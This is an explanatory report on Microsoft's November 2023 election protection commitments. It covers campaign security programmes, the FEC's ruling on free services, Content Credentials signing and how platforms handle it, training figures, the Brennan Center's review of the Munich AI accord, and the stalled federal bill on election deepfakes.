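# Microsoft's November 2023 Election Protection Commitments

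## The November 2023 announcement and the help for campaigns and election offices

Microsoft's Election Protection Commitments are four principles and five practical steps that the company announced on 7 November 2023, a year before the US presidential election. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Teresa Hutson, its corporate vice president for Technology for Fundamental Rights, set them out in *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections*. They wrote that more than two billion people would have the chance to vote in nationwide elections over the next 14 months. They were concerned about deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images or video that falsely show a person saying or doing something, and about the older threats of hacked accounts and attacks on election systems.

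Alongside the announcement, Microsoft released a threat assessment from the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), a team that tracks foreign influence operations. The assessment, *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023), dated 8 November, warned that 2024 might be the first US presidential election in which several authoritarian states tried to interfere at once. MTAC ranked Russia as the most committed and capable of these states, and expected it to reuse social media accounts from earlier campaigns and make more convincing fake news videos with generative AI. Iran, with fewer resources, would probably act late and combine hacking with propaganda. China had accounts posing as Americans, but few people were paying attention to them.

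Most of this was prediction, since MTAC had seen only limited Russian activity around the US primaries and no cyberattack that it could tie to the 2024 race. Its analysts thought the most sophisticated attackers would steal material from their targets and leak it at a well-chosen moment, and deepfakes did not dominate their assessment. This helps explain why so much of the package concerned ordinary account security and technical support.

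The four principles each address a different group. Voters have a right to transparent and authoritative information about elections. Candidates should be able to show which content comes from their campaign, and should have recourse when someone uses AI to distort their likeness and deceive the public. Campaigns should protect themselves against cyber threats and learn to handle AI, with affordable tools and training to help them. Election authorities should be able to run a secure and resilient process, again with access to suitable tools. The five steps were these:

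1. Microsoft would launch Content Credentials as a Service, a tool with which campaigns could sign their photos and videos.
2. A Campaign Success Team would advise political campaigns on AI and cybersecurity.
3. An Election Communications Hub would connect election authorities with Microsoft's security and support staff around an election.
4. The company would back laws against election deepfakes, starting with a bipartisan bill in the US Senate.
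5. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would direct voters to authoritative election information, and MTAC would publish regular reports on foreign influence.

The signing tool, the team and the hub were new, but the team was to promote two existing security programmes, Microsoft 365 for Campaigns and AccountGuard, and the hub built on a third, Azure for Elections. For Bing, the company added partners to those it already had.

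### The Campaign Success Team

Microsoft placed the team in Tech for Social Impact, a unit of Microsoft Philanthropies. The team's job was to help campaigns navigate AI, counter online influence operations and protect the authenticity of their own content. Campaigns contacted it through a web form. According to Microsoft's *Contact the Campaign Success Team*, only national committees and federal or statewide campaigns could use the service. Microsoft referred local campaigns, which often have the fewest staff, to its online resources.

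Besides protection, the contact form mentioned training in how to "leverage AI". The team's public page, Microsoft's *Navigating campaigns in the era of AI*, listed a question about guarding against deepfakes beside one about whether AI could make a campaign more productive. The team was therefore teaching campaigns to use a technology that Microsoft sells, as well as to defend themselves against it.

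Microsoft 365 for Campaigns, one of the two programmes the announcement promoted, is a paid package of email, file storage and office software, with security settings simple enough for a campaign without technical staff. It launched at $5 per user per month, as reported in Campaigns & Elections' *Microsoft Unveils Low-Cost Cybersecurity Service As FEC Ruling Looms*. In August 2026 the price was $5.50, the same as nonprofits pay, according to Microsoft's *Democracy Forward Initiative*.

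AccountGuard, which dates from 2018, is free to eligible organisations that already use Microsoft 365. Once Microsoft has confirmed that an applicant is eligible, the organisation can invite its affiliates to add their personal email accounts. If Microsoft's security teams verify that a known state-backed group has threatened or compromised one of these accounts, they notify the organisation and, where possible, the person concerned, and recommend what to do next. At first only campaigns, parties and some nonprofits could join. StateScoop's *Microsoft expands security offerings to election officials* reports that Microsoft opened the service to state and local election officials and to members of Congress during the coronavirus pandemic.

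Personal accounts matter because attackers can use them to reach a campaign. In *Securing US Elections from Nation-State Adversaries*, Smith (2024) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that an Iranian group had broken into a US political operative's personal account in June 2024 and used it to send a phishing email to a staff member of a presidential campaign. Microsoft's products blocked the email, and the company alerted both the operative and the campaign. Smith did not say whether either had enrolled in AccountGuard.

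In the same testimony, dated 18 September 2024, Smith said AccountGuard covered more than 5.4 million mailboxes in 35 countries. That total includes high-risk users of every kind, and journalists, think tanks, human rights groups and nonprofits can all qualify. Smith gave no separate number for campaigns and no starting figure from November 2023, so it is impossible to tell how many joined because of the new team. Microsoft also cautions in *What is AccountGuard?* that the service does not make anyone "hack-proof" and that customers remain responsible for their own security.

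### Why free help raises a campaign-finance question

US law bars corporations from contributing to federal candidates and party committees. A contribution includes "anything of value", so a service that a company gives away or sells below its usual price can count as an illegal in-kind contribution. Free cybersecurity for a presidential campaign appears, on its face, to be such a contribution.

Before offering AccountGuard to candidates, Microsoft asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance rules, whether it could. In *Advisory Opinion 2018-11* (2018), the FEC said yes. A corporation may vary its prices for political customers if it does so for commercial reasons, but a wish for publicity or goodwill is not enough. In 1996 the commission had refused to let the online service CompuServe give political committees free access in return for promotion.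 Microsoft argued that a successful hack of election-related customers would do severe and lasting damage to its brand, and that running the service would yield valuable data about online threats. The commission accepted both points. It also noted that the service was nonpartisan and that Microsoft already tailored packages, prices and free training to other kinds of customer.

The argument has a weakness, since protecting a brand is not very different from earning goodwill. The Campaign Legal Center, a group that works on campaign-finance law, raised a related concern in its *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2018-11, Draft A* (2018). It agreed that foreign interference was an urgent problem but pointed out that Microsoft did not propose to give non-political customers the same services free. In reply, the commission compared customers within a class of "election-sensitive" users, which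 included nonprofits and vendors as well as political committees. The commissioners approved the plan by four votes to none, after changes that stressed the foreign threat, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Microsoft OK to Help Candidates Curb Cyber Threats, FEC Says*.

It is less clear how far the ruling covers the Campaign Success Team. The FEC considered a security service, five years before the team existed, and told Microsoft that it could not rely on the opinion if any material fact changed. The commission's remarks about free workshops support the case for training sessions, but individual advice to a campaign on how to use AI is further from what it approved. In a 2024 letter to Senator Mark Warner, signed by Hutson, Microsoft allowed for legal limits by saying that its help to campaigns and election officials was free "where legally allowable".

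The opinion interprets only the federal statute, not state law. Microsoft cites local regulations as the reason it does not offer AccountGuard to state political campaigns in Colorado, Delaware, Illinois, Oklahoma, Wisconsin or Wyoming, or to state elections departments in California.

### The Election Communications Hub

The third step let election authorities contact Microsoft's security and support teams through the hub in the days and weeks before a vote and get quick help with "any major security challenges". Smith and Hutson did not define "major" or promise a response time.

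Microsoft's later *Canada is Heading into a Federal Election* (2025) is more specific about who could use the hub. The company offered prioritised support to national, provincial and local election bodies, and to national and provincial political parties, provided they were Microsoft customers. An authority that ran its systems on another company's products would not have been eligible.

The hub built on Azure for Elections, a programme for US state and local agencies and their partners. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service. The programme's main work comes before election week, when Microsoft's engineers review the security of systems such as voter registration databases and voter information portals, check how well they would withstand a failure, and analyse whether they can carry the expected load. During election week, the company adds its highest tier of support for faults and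 attacks. Smith testified that the programme had helped more than half of US states since 2018, along with many counties and cities. The hub offered the support part of the programme to authorities in other countries.

South Africa's Independent Electoral Commission is the named authority with the clearest connection to the hub. In *Combatting the deceptive use of AI in elections*, Microsoft says the commission gave it the opportunity to speak to a liaison committee of political parties about the hub's launch. This shows only that the commission introduced Microsoft to the parties. No public record has come to light of any authority, in South Africa or elsewhere, requesting help from the hub during an incident, and Microsoft does not appear to have published a count of requests.

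In his testimony seven weeks before the US election, Smith described AccountGuard, Azure for Elections, a team of security advisers for federal campaigns and state election departments, and a situation room that Microsoft was setting up for November. He did not mention the hub or the Campaign Success Team. He reported that Microsoft had helped an organisation supporting the presidential election to recover from a cyberattack in July 2024, which investigators later attributed to a state-affiliated group in China, but he did not say how the organisation had contacted the company. Perhaps the hub was busy and Microsoft did not discuss its work publicly because it wanted to protect its customers, as security firms often do, but it is equally possible that few authorities ever used it.

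### Counting the people trained

Microsoft's training sessions taught parties, candidates and officials what deepfakes are, how hard they can be to spot and what a campaign can do about them. Training is the only part of this work for which Microsoft published totals, and its three totals do not agree. The first was a forecast in the letter to Warner. The second came from Smith's testimony, and Microsoft repeated it in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company*. The third was in an email of 22 January 2025 from Matthew Masterson, Microsoft's director of information integrity, to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University.

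| Source | Period | Audience | Sessions | Places | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's letter to Warner, 2024 (forecast) | February 2024 to the US election | Political entities | Hundreds | Four continents | Nearly 1,000 |
| Smith, September 2024 | "So far this year" | Political stakeholders | Over 150 | 23 countries | Over 4,700 |
| Masterson's email, January 2025 | "In total", no dates | Major parties and campaigns | Hundreds | Over 20 countries | Over 3,000 |

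If over 4,700 people had attended by September, the total for the whole year should be at least that high, but Masterson's figure is lower. "Over three thousand" is literally true of 4,700, but it would be odd for a company to understate its own success that way.

More likely, the counts cover different things. Smith included public education sessions at the Republican and Democratic conventions, where one event could draw many people. Masterson described a narrower category, deepfake training for parties and campaigns, although he also mentioned the conventions. The averages also suggest different kinds of event. Smith's numbers average about 31 people per session. The forecast given to Warner was at least 200 sessions for fewer than 1,000 people, which implies five or fewer per session and would fit briefings for small groups of campaign staff.

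Microsoft did not publish a definition that would settle the matter. By its own account, it trained several thousand people in more than 20 countries, well above its forecast. The three figures don't measure whether participants learned anything or acted on it later.

### The Munich accord and the Brennan Center's review

Both the letter to Warner and the email to the Brennan Center were replies to questions about a different promise. In February 2024, three months after Microsoft's announcement, technology companies unveiled a voluntary agreement at the Munich Security Conference. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 27 signatories, among them Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. The accord deals with AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake candidates or election officials, or that give voters false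 information about when, where and how to vote. Its signatories made eight commitments:

- develop technology to reduce the risk from such content
- assess their own AI models for it
- try to detect it on their platforms
- respond to it appropriately
- work with other companies
- be open with the public about what they do
- consult civil society and experts
- support public awareness

A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated how well each company had kept its commitments under the accord. It is the closest thing to an outside check on Microsoft's election work, though it did not cover the five steps of November 2023. The reviewers used three sets of company statements: replies to questions Warner sent in May 2024, progress updates on the accord's website from September, and responses to the center's own request in December. They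 rated each commitment as, in effect, met, partly met, or not met, and used a company's best rating from the three sources as its final score.

Microsoft was one of six companies that responded every time. The Brennan Center scored it as having met six of the eight commitments. It rated Microsoft "partially met" on openness with the public, because the company had mentioned no reports on the deceptive election content it removed, and "not met" on assessing its models. OpenAI received the top rating on all eight.

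Those scores depend heavily on how much a company chose to write. Masterson's email alone would have left Microsoft with two commitments met, two partly met and four not met; most of the rest of its score came from the longer letter to Warner. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that "not met" also covered cases where a company had provided no information. Microsoft may well have tested its models for election risks and not mentioned it.

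More importantly, the reviewers accepted every claim as true, which makes the good scores less credible. They acknowledged that they had not verified companies' work or assessed the numbers companies cited, and blamed the accord for having no common measures or provision for independent audits. Their notes on Microsoft record the 4,700 training participants from the progress update. The center also had Masterson's email, which gave a total of over 3,000, but the scoring method did not require reviewers to ask why the two figures differed. Microsoft's six passes are therefore good evidence that it reported more fully than most signatories, but much weaker evidence about the work it did.

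### What was still on offer for the 2026 midterms

In August 2026, three months before the US midterm elections, Microsoft was still enrolling campaigns in Microsoft 365 for Campaigns and organisations in AccountGuard, which by then covered 40 countries. Microsoft also announced on its news site that its Elections and Societal Resilience Team was preparing to bring back "Check. Recheck. Vote.", a voter education campaign from 2024.

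No known record shows that the Campaign Success Team or the Election Communications Hub was available for those midterms. Microsoft was offering the hub in Canada in March 2025, and the team's contact form was still online that September. In August 2025, the company rebranded the partner newsletter of Tech for Social Impact, the team's parent unit, as Microsoft Elevate, according to Microsoft's *Nonprofit newsletters*. Either service may have closed or continued under another name.

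## Content Credentials as a Service: signing campaign photos and videos

The first of the five steps was the signing tool. Smith and Hutson promised that voters could see who had made a signed photo or video, when and how, and whether AI had generated it. They wrote that this information would stay attached to the file and create "a permanent record" wherever the file appeared.

The tool uses an open technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other organisations started in 2021. The standard sets out how to attach a signed record, known as Content Credentials, to a media file. The record covers the file's provenance, meaning who made it, when, with what tool, and how it was later edited. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz (2024), in *Together*, compared the record to a wax seal on an envelope, which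 shows who sent it and that nobody has tampered with the contents.

### How signing and checking work

When a campaign signs a photo, the software goes through four steps:

1. It runs the image data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same data always produce the same string. If one pixel changes, the string changes too, and in practice nobody can construct a second image that produces the original string.
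2. It gathers statements about the photo, such as the time, the camera or app, the edits and any use of AI. These statements and the hash go into a bundle called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the campaign or its signing service should hold. It adds a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to the campaign.
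4. It embeds the signed manifest in the file.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft research report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how a viewer's software checks a signed image. The software looks for a manifest, verifies the signature and confirms that the certificate is on a list of trusted signers. It then recomputes the image's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

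Altering the picture changes its hash, so the new hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. Replacing the old hash would break the signature, and making a new signature in the campaign's name requires the campaign's private key.

Smith and Hutson described the credentials as "digital watermarking", which is misleading. A hidden watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that a detector can read but people don't notice. Content Credentials are metadata stored in the same file as the picture, and they don't change the picture. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the metadata, so a watermark can survive one, as Horvitz noted, while the credentials are lost. But metadata can hold a full editing history, and the hash comparison gives an exact answer, whereas a watermark holds little information and detectors sometimes miss one or find one that isn't there.

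Young and colleagues recommend using both a manifest and a hidden watermark where possible. The watermark would carry an identification number that leads to a copy of the manifest on a server, so a checker could still find the manifest after someone had stripped it from the file. This only partly solves the screenshot problem, because a screenshot is a new file with a different hash. The checker could find the old manifest but could not confirm that the picture was unchanged. Microsoft does not mention a hidden watermark in its public descriptions of the campaign tool.

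### What happens to a rally photo

Suppose a campaign signs a photo of a rally and posts the original on its website. A reporter downloads it and checks it on a verification site. The signature is valid, the hashes match, and the reporter sees the campaign's name and the photo's history.

An opponent then erases half the crowd and posts the result with the manifest still attached. The hashes no longer match, so the check fails. The reporter now knows that someone changed the file after the campaign signed it, but not who. However, a more careful forger would post a screenshot of the altered photo, leaving no credential to check.

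If a supporter shares a screenshot of the genuine photo, the screenshot doesn't carry the credential. A deepfake of the candidate falling off the stage has no credential either if the software used to make it doesn't add one. The checking site finds no credentials in these files, so a voter can't use it to tell the real picture from a fake. As long as most genuine pictures have no credential, the lack of one is not evidence of forgery.

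Credentials can even help discredit a genuine photo. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone makes a trivial change to a real photo with an AI image editor. The editor signs the new version and accurately records that AI modified it. If a platform then shows only a short label such as "AI", viewers may think the whole photo is invented. Young and colleagues propose showing viewers which part of the photo changed, with a thumbnail of the original where possible.

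In April 2024, Microsoft wrote in *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections* that people who see media with valid credentials "can be certain" that the campaign, party or newsroom released it. The screenshots and the deepfake don't contradict this, since they have no credentials. The statement is nearly right for the signed original, but "certain" is too strong.

A successful check proves that someone used a particular key to sign this exact file. It shows that the campaign signed it only if nobody has stolen the key and the authority that issued the certificate correctly identified the campaign. Young and colleagues warn that an attacker could sign a fake with a stolen certificate, or obtain one that appears to belong to somebody else. The defence is an up-to-date trust list. C2PA's programme for certifying signing products, checking tools and certificate authorities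 started only in 2025, after the elections for which Microsoft built its tool. A much cruder trick is to paste the credentials icon onto a picture and hope that nobody clicks on it.

A genuine campaign can still sign a misleading picture, such as a staged scene or a photo with a false date. Microsoft wrote that viewers could see whether media had been altered, but the history starts when the organisation adds the credentials. If a staff member removes a heckler from a photo before signing it, the history may not show the edit. Young and colleagues say that validated provenance does not prove that content is true.

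### The private preview

Microsoft released the service on schedule, under the name Content Integrity tools. It had promised a private preview, a test release open only to users whom the company admits, for the spring of 2024. By 22 April US political campaigns already had access, and on that day Microsoft extended the preview to political parties and campaigns in the EU and to news organisations around the world. British parties could apply too. The tools had three components:

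- a private web application for adding credentials to existing photos, videos and audio
- a private smartphone app that adds credentials as the user takes a picture or makes a recording
- a public website where anyone can check a file for credentials

Campaigns applied through the Campaign Success Team, and newsrooms through Microsoft's Journalism Hub. The preview was free through 2024. In its letter to Senator Warner, Microsoft called the signing tool Content Integrity Certify and the public site Content Integrity Check, and said election authorities could also join the pilot.

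The smartphone app came from a partnership with Truepic, which makes software for authenticating photos and videos. According to *Truepic's Secure Camera Enhances Microsoft's Content Integrity Tools*, the software verifies the device and the image and attaches credentials at the instant of capture. This closes much of the gap that the heckler example exposes, because the record starts before anyone can edit the picture. A phone is also a better place to sign than a PC. According to Young and colleagues, a PC's owner can usually modify any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest, while current iPhones and Android phones can detect such tampering and protect an app from it.

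The two companies had worked together before. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, local photographers used a prototype to document damage to cultural sites while faked war pictures were spreading. Ho says in *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*, a feature Microsoft published on 3 October 2024, that this prototype led to the Content Integrity tools. A month before the US election, the signing application was still in private preview, and Microsoft had added a browser extension that scans web pages for credentials.

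### Who used it

Microsoft does not appear to have published how many campaigns signed photos or videos with the tools. Ho wrote that "several" political, elections and media organisations were using them, but did not name any. The letter to Warner describes who could join the pilot but not how many did, and Masterson's email to the Brennan Center, written after the election, gives no figure. No campaign seems to have said publicly that it used the tools. This is odd, because they are meant to show the public where a picture came from, and a campaign that signed its photos would have had good reason to tell voters to look for the credentials.

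The clearest named user during the 2024 elections was Obturador, a Mexican photojournalism agency. Truepic reported in *German Marshall Fund Launches Elections Content Credentials Repository* (2025) that Obturador trained its photographers on Microsoft's tools and used the tools during Mexico's presidential election and the transition that followed. The German Marshall Fund, a US policy organisation, put the agency's pictures in an online archive of election coverage. The archive also has pictures from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, which signed them with Truepic's own tool instead.

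Arizona followed on 13 January 2025, when its secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, announced a pilot with Microsoft and Truepic, according to the press release that Truepic reprinted as *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025). His staff used Microsoft's tools to take credentialed photos of the state legislature's opening day and published them on a page of certified media. Fontes compared the credentials to "a blue checkmark for photos and videos" and said he would encourage other leaders to adopt them. The release cautioned that it would not always be possible to add or see credentials on official media, and that voters should stay vigilant.

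Masterson told the Brennan Center that this was the first time a chief election official had used Content Credentials to give voters a signal of trust. If he was right, no chief election official had done so during the 2024 elections, although Microsoft had offered election authorities the tool. The Arizona pilot began ten weeks after the US vote, with ceremonial photos that few people had a motive to fake. The office was also not an arm's-length customer, since its own presentation listed Masterson as a member of its advisory committee on AI (Arizona Secretary of State, 2025).

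The preview's free period ended at the end of 2024, and Microsoft does not seem to have announced a general release, a price or a closure. In May 2026, Microsoft's page for campaigns still described Content Credentials as a way for candidates to keep control of their content and likeness, but gave no price and no information about the preview.

### Whether platforms keep and show credentials

A signed photo helps ordinary voters only if the credential appears where they see the photo, usually a social media feed. In 2024 LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, began to put a credentials icon on images and videos uploaded with C2PA metadata, starting with the main feed. Masterson called LinkedIn the first major platform to display the credentials.

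Results elsewhere have been poor, and LinkedIn's own record is mixed. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it had Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. Every platform stripped the credentials. Only YouTube indicated that the clip wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to open. LinkedIn declined to comment on the record.

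Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test of labels in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports Indicator's second audit, some months later, in which LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67% each. YouTube labelled roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

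LinkedIn also did well in a small demonstration by Young and colleagues. The image they shared on several platforms was made with Microsoft Designer and had credentials dated 17 February 2026. LinkedIn automatically displayed the icon, which users could click for details. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the person posting the image chose to add one.

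None of these tests used a real photo signed by a campaign, so they don't show how well Microsoft's tool would have worked. The Post's result is the most relevant, since a platform that strips credentials from an AI video may well strip them from a campaign video too. Indicator's percentages are less relevant, because a platform could label every AI image and still not display a campaign's name on a genuine photo, which is what the campaign needs. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

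Credentials can also disappear before a file reaches any platform. While testing labels for a guide, Indicator found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata, as did cropping. Smith and Hutson's promise of a "permanent record" was never realistic for metadata. California's AI Transparency Act may help somewhat. According to Young and colleagues, it will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data from January 2027, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it.

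Microsoft's own researchers were cautious about what the technology can do. They examined 60 combinations of results from checking a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint (a rough hash that stays the same after small changes). Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of them relied on a C2PA manifest whose hash matched the file. The researchers advised companies to consider showing the public only high-confidence results, and social media sites to preserve the details of edits. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* notes that it is unclear whether Microsoft will follow its own recommendations.

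### If deceivers do not sign

One objection is that people who make deepfakes will not sign them. The Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore calls C2PA a provenance register rather than an AI detector, because it works only if the creator agrees to leave a record. Someone acting in bad faith can make a file without credentials or remove them with a screen recording.

Supporters of the standard largely accept this, but reply that signing is for honest senders who want to prove that something is theirs. Young and colleagues describe secure metadata as ideal for "well-intentioned actors", and argue that a digital signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against a claim that a real image is fake. Truepic makes the same case with the term "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when they can dismiss authentic images as fakes.

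The reply is sound when an opponent says that the rally photo is fake. The campaign can give reporters the signed original, and they can check it no matter what social media platforms did to the copies. The tool would have been useful to campaigns for this even if no voter ever clicked on an icon. It helps much less against the deepfake of the candidate falling off the stage, because proving which videos the campaign released doesn't prove that a video it never released is false.

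A missing signature would matter more if people came to expect one. Andrew Jenks, Microsoft's director of media provenance and C2PA's chair, told Ho that as sourcing becomes easier to identify, people may become more sceptical of material without it. That scepticism would also hurt some honest people. Young and colleagues give the example of citizens who film human rights abuses without access to provenance tools. Others may have the tools but not want their names in the file for fear of retaliation. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* describes a prototype that would let people check a file while protecting the signer's identity.

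If the public distrusted unsigned media, a candidate could more easily deny a genuine secret recording, because it would never have the campaign's signature. Local campaigns, which the Campaign Success Team did not serve, would have had to find another way to sign their photos.

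## The federal bill on election deepfakes that Microsoft endorsed

In November 2023, Smith and Hutson endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act as Microsoft's fourth step. The Senate bill would ban certain deepfakes of federal candidates and let the candidates sue, in line with Smith and Hutson's principle that candidates should have recourse. It addresses fakes made by people outside a campaign. Signing its own photos does little to protect a campaign from such fakes. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

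### What the bill would ban

Five senators introduced the current Senate version, S. 1213, the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), on 31 March 2025. It would add a section to the Federal Election Campaign Act, the main federal law on campaign money. The section would ban anyone from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated images, audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or solicit funds. The same ban would apply to public communications that promote or attack a federal candidate.

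Media must pass two tests to count as deceptive:

1. It is the product of AI that uses machine learning, and it appears authentic. This covers both wholly invented media and altered recordings.
2. A reasonable person, considering its quality and where it appeared, would believe that it accurately shows something that the person in it never said or did. It is also enough if the alteration gives that person a fundamentally different understanding from the original.

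The second test leaves out routine edits, such as brightening a photo with an AI tool. The bill defines "deceptive" but not "materially", so courts would have to decide what "materially" adds. They would also have to decide what "knowingly" covers. That word probably protects a supporter who forwards a fake believing it is real, but the text doesn't make this explicit.

The bill exempts satire and parody without requiring a label. Broadcasters and streaming services may show a deepfake in genuine news coverage if they make clear that its authenticity is in question. Newspapers, magazines and online publications may publish one if they state that it doesn't accurately represent the candidate.

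A candidate who appears in a banned deepfake could seek an injunction to stop its distribution, and courts would have to give the case priority. The candidate could also sue the distributor for damages, and the court could make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. The candidate would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Because the ban would be part of federal campaign law, the FEC could presumably enforce it too.

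S. 1213 repeats the text that a Senate committee approved in 2024. That text differs from the original *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023), S. 2770, in three ways. The committee wrote a longer definition of AI, replaced "with the intent to" influence an election with "for the purpose of" doing so, and deleted a clause that made every violation defamation per se. Under that clause, a court would have presumed damage to the candidate's reputation without proof. The current House bill, H.R. 5272, keeps the original wording, including the defamation clause, so the two chambers would have to agree on a text before either bill could become law.

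### The New Hampshire robocall

Days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received robocalls in which an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to stay home and save their vote for November, according to *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026).

The call appears to meet every element of the ban, and none of the exceptions fits. Biden was running for re-election, and federal law treats people as candidates once they have raised or spent more than $5,000, whether or not their names are on a particular ballot. AI produced the voice, it sounded authentic, and Biden had not spoken the words. Steven Kramer, the consultant behind the scheme, must have known that the voice was fake, and a message telling people to skip a primary is strong evidence that its purpose was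 to influence the election.

The remedies would have been less useful. Only Biden could have sued, not the voters who received the call. An injunction could have stopped further calls but not undone those already made. Biden won the primary on write-in votes, so he would have struggled to prove that the call had harmed him.

Existing law produced mixed results. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million under rules against faking caller ID. New Hampshire charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. His defence argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on its ballot. The federal bill would have made the second argument much weaker, since it protects anyone running for federal office.

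Powers Gardner and Cleland, however, want legislators to ban the deceptive conduct, whatever tool someone uses. They don't think the case shows a need for laws about AI. If Kramer had hired an impressionist to read the same script, the federal bill would not have applied.

### What federal election law already covers

In September 2024 the FEC agreed that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applies to campaigns that use AI. The ban prohibits federal candidates and their employees or agents from falsely claiming to speak or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. It also prohibits anyone from pretending to speak for a candidate or party to raise money. The FEC's interpretation confirms that using AI is no defence, but the FEC cannot extend the ban beyond what Congress wrote in the statute.

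An independent group can therefore distribute a deepfake of a candidate without violating this ban, as long as it isn't soliciting funds. Even a rival campaign could argue that the ban doesn't cover a fake video of its opponent taking a bribe, since the campaign isn't claiming to speak for the opponent. Kramer's robocall impersonated Biden, but the first part of the ban would have applied only if Kramer had been acting for another federal candidate. A candidate can complain to the FEC but cannot use the ban to sue for damages.

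In July 2026, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna proposed the *AI Ads Act* (2026) to close part of this gap. The bill would add AI-generated content to the existing ban. It would also remove the requirement that a misrepresentation be "damaging", as the news agency IANS reported in *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026).

### Stalled in two Congresses

Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 2770 in September 2023 with two other Democrats and the Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists a third Republican, Pete Ricketts, among the bill's sponsors. On 15 May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired, approved the bill along with two others on AI and elections.

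The committee vote on S. 2770 was probably 9 to 2, but published accounts conflict. The law firm Akin's *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024) reports that S. 2770 advanced unanimously and that a bill on voluntary guidelines for election administrators advanced 9 to 2. However, the law firm Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* reports that Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, supported the guidelines bill and opposed S. 2770, so Akin seems to have swapped the two results.

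On 31 July 2024 Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass S. 2770 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Fischer objected, according to the Congressional Record (2024), and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

The 2025 bills have made less progress. The Senate sent S. 1213 to the Rules Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) lists no later action. Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced H.R. 5272 in September 2025. The official status file from GovInfo (2025) shows that a fourth cosponsor joined in April 2026, making three Republicans and one Democrat, but lists no committee action. No known record shows that either bill had advanced by early December 2026, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

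In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved another deepfake bill, which would make online platforms remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill was not specific to elections.

### What Microsoft asked for

Klobuchar named Microsoft on the Senate floor as a supporter of S. 2770, along with OpenAI, IBM and Salesforce. Seven weeks later, in his Senate testimony, Smith asked Congress to pass the bill. He also asked for a "deepfake fraud statute" that federal and state law enforcement could use against AI-generated scams, and a requirement that AI providers label synthetic content with state-of-the-art provenance tools. He supported the FEC's interpretation as well.

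Smith told the senators that the election bill prohibits using AI to generate deceptive content for political ads. The bill actually bans distributing such content, in ads or elsewhere, but not making it. This favours Microsoft. If a campaign made a deepfake with a Microsoft image generator and posted it, the campaign could be liable, but Microsoft would not be liable merely for supplying the tool. LinkedIn would also face little risk, since hosting a post is rarely evidence of a purpose to influence an election.

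The labelling requirement would also have been easier for Microsoft than for many competitors. Smith said the company already added Content Credentials to every image from its most popular consumer image generators. A 2026 House bill on the same subject does not go as far. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 8893, Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* describes support for research, testing and standards on the origin of digital content, but no duty to label it.

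Smith advised states to ban "materially deceptive" AI-generated ads or require disclosure, with exceptions to protect free speech. California had just enacted a similar law, which a federal judge blocked two weeks after Smith testified.

### The free-speech objection

Fischer had raised the constitutional problem before that ruling. In committee she said S. 2770 failed to balance innovation, deceptive uses of AI and free speech. On the Senate floor she said the bill was too broad, its vague terms would discourage protected speech, and it would cover ads made with common editing programs. She also objected that it reused parts of the For the People Act, an election bill she called partisan.

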